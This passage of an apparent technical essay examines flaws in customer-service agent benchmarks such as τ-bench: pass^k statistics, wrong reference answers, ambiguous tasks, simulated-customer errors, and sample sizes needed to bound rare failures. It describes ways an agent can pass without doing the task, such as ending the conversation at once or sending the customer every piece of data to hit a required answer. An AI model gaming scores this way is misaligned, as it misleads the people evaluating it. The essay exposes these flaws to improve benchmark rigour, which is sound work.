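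Pass^4 can't be higher than pass^1 or lower than the fourth power of pass^1. For the 8-billion-parameter model, pass^4 could therefore have been anywhere from 0.3% to 22.7% before reinforcement learning and from 1.4% to 34.7% after it. These ranges overlap, so pass^4 could have fallen even though pass^1 rose.

I still expect some improvement, because raising the success rate on a task from 60% to 90% raises its pass^4 from 13% to 66%. The last few failures are harder to remove, since GRPO gets little signal from tasks that the agent nearly always solves. At a 98% success rate, pass^4 is 92%, but the chance of 100 successes in a row is only 13%. Testing the supervised policy and the final policy several times on the same new tasks would show how much consistency improved, and would take little compute compared with the training.

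### Wrong answers and unclear instructions

Sierra released the delayed-flight task with the wrong reference answer. It included a $150 certificate, so an agent had to break the policy to pass. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task and found this error and many similar ones. One retail answer exchanged an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option. The researchers estimate that such errors limited scores to roughly 70% for airline tasks and 92% for retail tasks.

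They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. In some cases, a customer with two credit cards on file was told only to pay with "the credit card", but the scoring program accepted just one of them. An agent that picks a card at random succeeds half the time, so its pass^4 on that task is about 6%. An ambiguous instruction therefore lowers pass^4 more than pass^1 and makes a competent agent look inconsistent, whereas a wrong reference answer lowers both by similar amounts.

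Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers and clarified the instructions. The table shows the effect on three models, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |

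GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks, gaining 33.6 points. If wrong answers affected about 30% of tasks, correcting them could not explain the whole gain, so the clearer instructions probably made some tasks easier too.

The faults also distorted the measured benefit of a safeguard from the same paper. The safeguard reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm before any command that changes data. It raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones. In retail, it raised Claude's score by 5.0 points on the original tasks but lowered it by 1.3 on the corrected ones. The paper describes the gains as consistently larger on the corrected tasks, which is true for Qwen but not for these two results.

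Other reviewers have identified different sets of faulty tasks. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton's leaderboard lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and offers a version with only the other 26. Sierra included more than 75 task fixes in τ³-bench, many of them from Amazon's audit and some from Anthropic. Scores from before and after March 2026 are therefore not directly comparable, even when the domain has the same name.

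New tasks need the same checking. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers, reviewers read all 580 test tasks and found that 101 needed correction. A person operating the tools completed selected tasks that every model had failed in every trial, which shows that those tasks were possible.

### Passing by doing nothing

Once the answer to the delayed-flight task is corrected, the agent should leave the database unchanged. An agent that ends the conversation immediately therefore gets full marks, unless the task also requires some text. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested such an agent on the original τ-bench, where it scored 38% in the airline domain and 6.0% in retail. Because it behaves identically every time, these are its pass^k scores for any k. In the airline domain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than this agent on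 pass^1, at 46.0%, but lower on pass^2, at 32.6%.

Checking for required text helps only if an agent can't produce that text by accident. In some tasks the text is as short as "4", so an agent could pass the check by sending the customer all the data it can find.

The second version, τ²-bench, has the same weakness. *Veritas* (2026) found 23 tasks in it on which an agent that does nothing still gets full marks, and excluded them from its experiments. But removing every such task from a benchmark would be a mistake, because refusing forbidden requests is part of the agent's job. A better scoring rule would also require the agent to look up the reservation and tell the customer why it can't help.

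Empty replies can also inflate the scores of weak models. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, counts empty and malformed outputs as failures. Applying the same rule to the original tasks substantially lowered the scores of small models such as Qwen3.5-4B, while repairing invalid tasks substantially raised the scores of strong models. The original benchmark therefore understated the gap between weak and strong models.

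### Errors by the simulated customer

The language model playing the customer can give a wrong detail, agree to something its instructions rule out or end the conversation too early. These mistakes count against the agent, and their effect grows with k because pass^k requires all k attempts to succeed. If the customer's mistakes cause 5% of attempts to fail, a perfect agent has a pass^4 of 81% and a pass^8 of 66%.

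In the setup that Bao and colleagues used, researchers can't remove this variation by fixing the random seed, because the simulated customer couldn't be seeded. They can instead read a sample of the failed conversations, count those in which the customer was at fault, and report pass^k with and without them. They should also use the same customer model in every test so that the results stay comparable.

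### Harm that leaves the database correct

Seven tools in the airline domain and eight in retail only look things up, without changing the database. An agent could disclose another customer's address, skip a required identity check or promise a refund that the policy doesn't allow, and still finish with the correct records. As with the booking assistants, a false confirmation also goes undetected when no booking was possible.

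This limits what researchers can conclude from the score. Cuadron and colleagues compared the number of data-changing commands in each attempt with the number in the reference answer. For Claude Sonnet 4 in the airline domain, each mismatch cut the odds of success by 96%, while a mismatch in the number of other actions cut them by only 19%. It makes sense to check data-changing commands most carefully, but success in this analysis depends mainly on the final data, so an action that changes no data could hardly have had a large effect, even if it badly harmed the customer.

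*τ²-Bench* (2025) divides its checks into four kinds: the state of the database, the information given to the customer, the actions taken, and plain-language statements about the conversation. The last kind could include a rule that the agent must not reveal another customer's details. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) recommends reporting separate results for the tool calls, the task and the outcome. Separate results would show which part failed, but somebody still has to write a check for each kind of harm.

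### How many attempts rule out a rare failure

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each attempt and makes n independent attempts without failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

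| Attempts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An agent that succeeds at a task four times out of four may therefore still fail at it more than half the time. Pass^4 is informative as an average over many tasks, but it provides very little evidence about any single one. To show that an agent issues a wrong refund less than once in 1,000 conversations, a developer needs about 3,000 conversations without a wrong refund. If one occurs, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of conversations, and the developer needs about 4,700 conversations to support the same claim.

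The cost of testing depends on the model. On Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, running an o4-mini agent on all the tasks cost $11.36, or about 23 cents per task. At that price, 3,000 attempts would cost about $680, but a bound of one failure in 100,000 would take 300,000 attempts and cost about $68,000.

If the 3,000 attempts consist of 60 attempts at each of 50 tasks, the bound of 0.1% applies only to those 50 tasks. Some failures may occur only in particular situations, such as when a customer has two bookings on the same day. The sample size for estimating the share of situations that cause trouble is 50, so even if every attempt succeeds, the upper bound on that share is about 6%. That bound also assumes that the 50 tasks are a random sample of what customers ask for. A developer worried about rare situations should therefore add more kinds of task before adding more attempts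 at each.

The scoring must also be able to detect the failure. A database comparison that finds no errors in 3,000 conversations does not bound how often the agent disclosed private data. Bounding that rate would require people or a second model to read the transcripts, and if they catch only half of the disclosures, the upper bound doubles to about 6/n.
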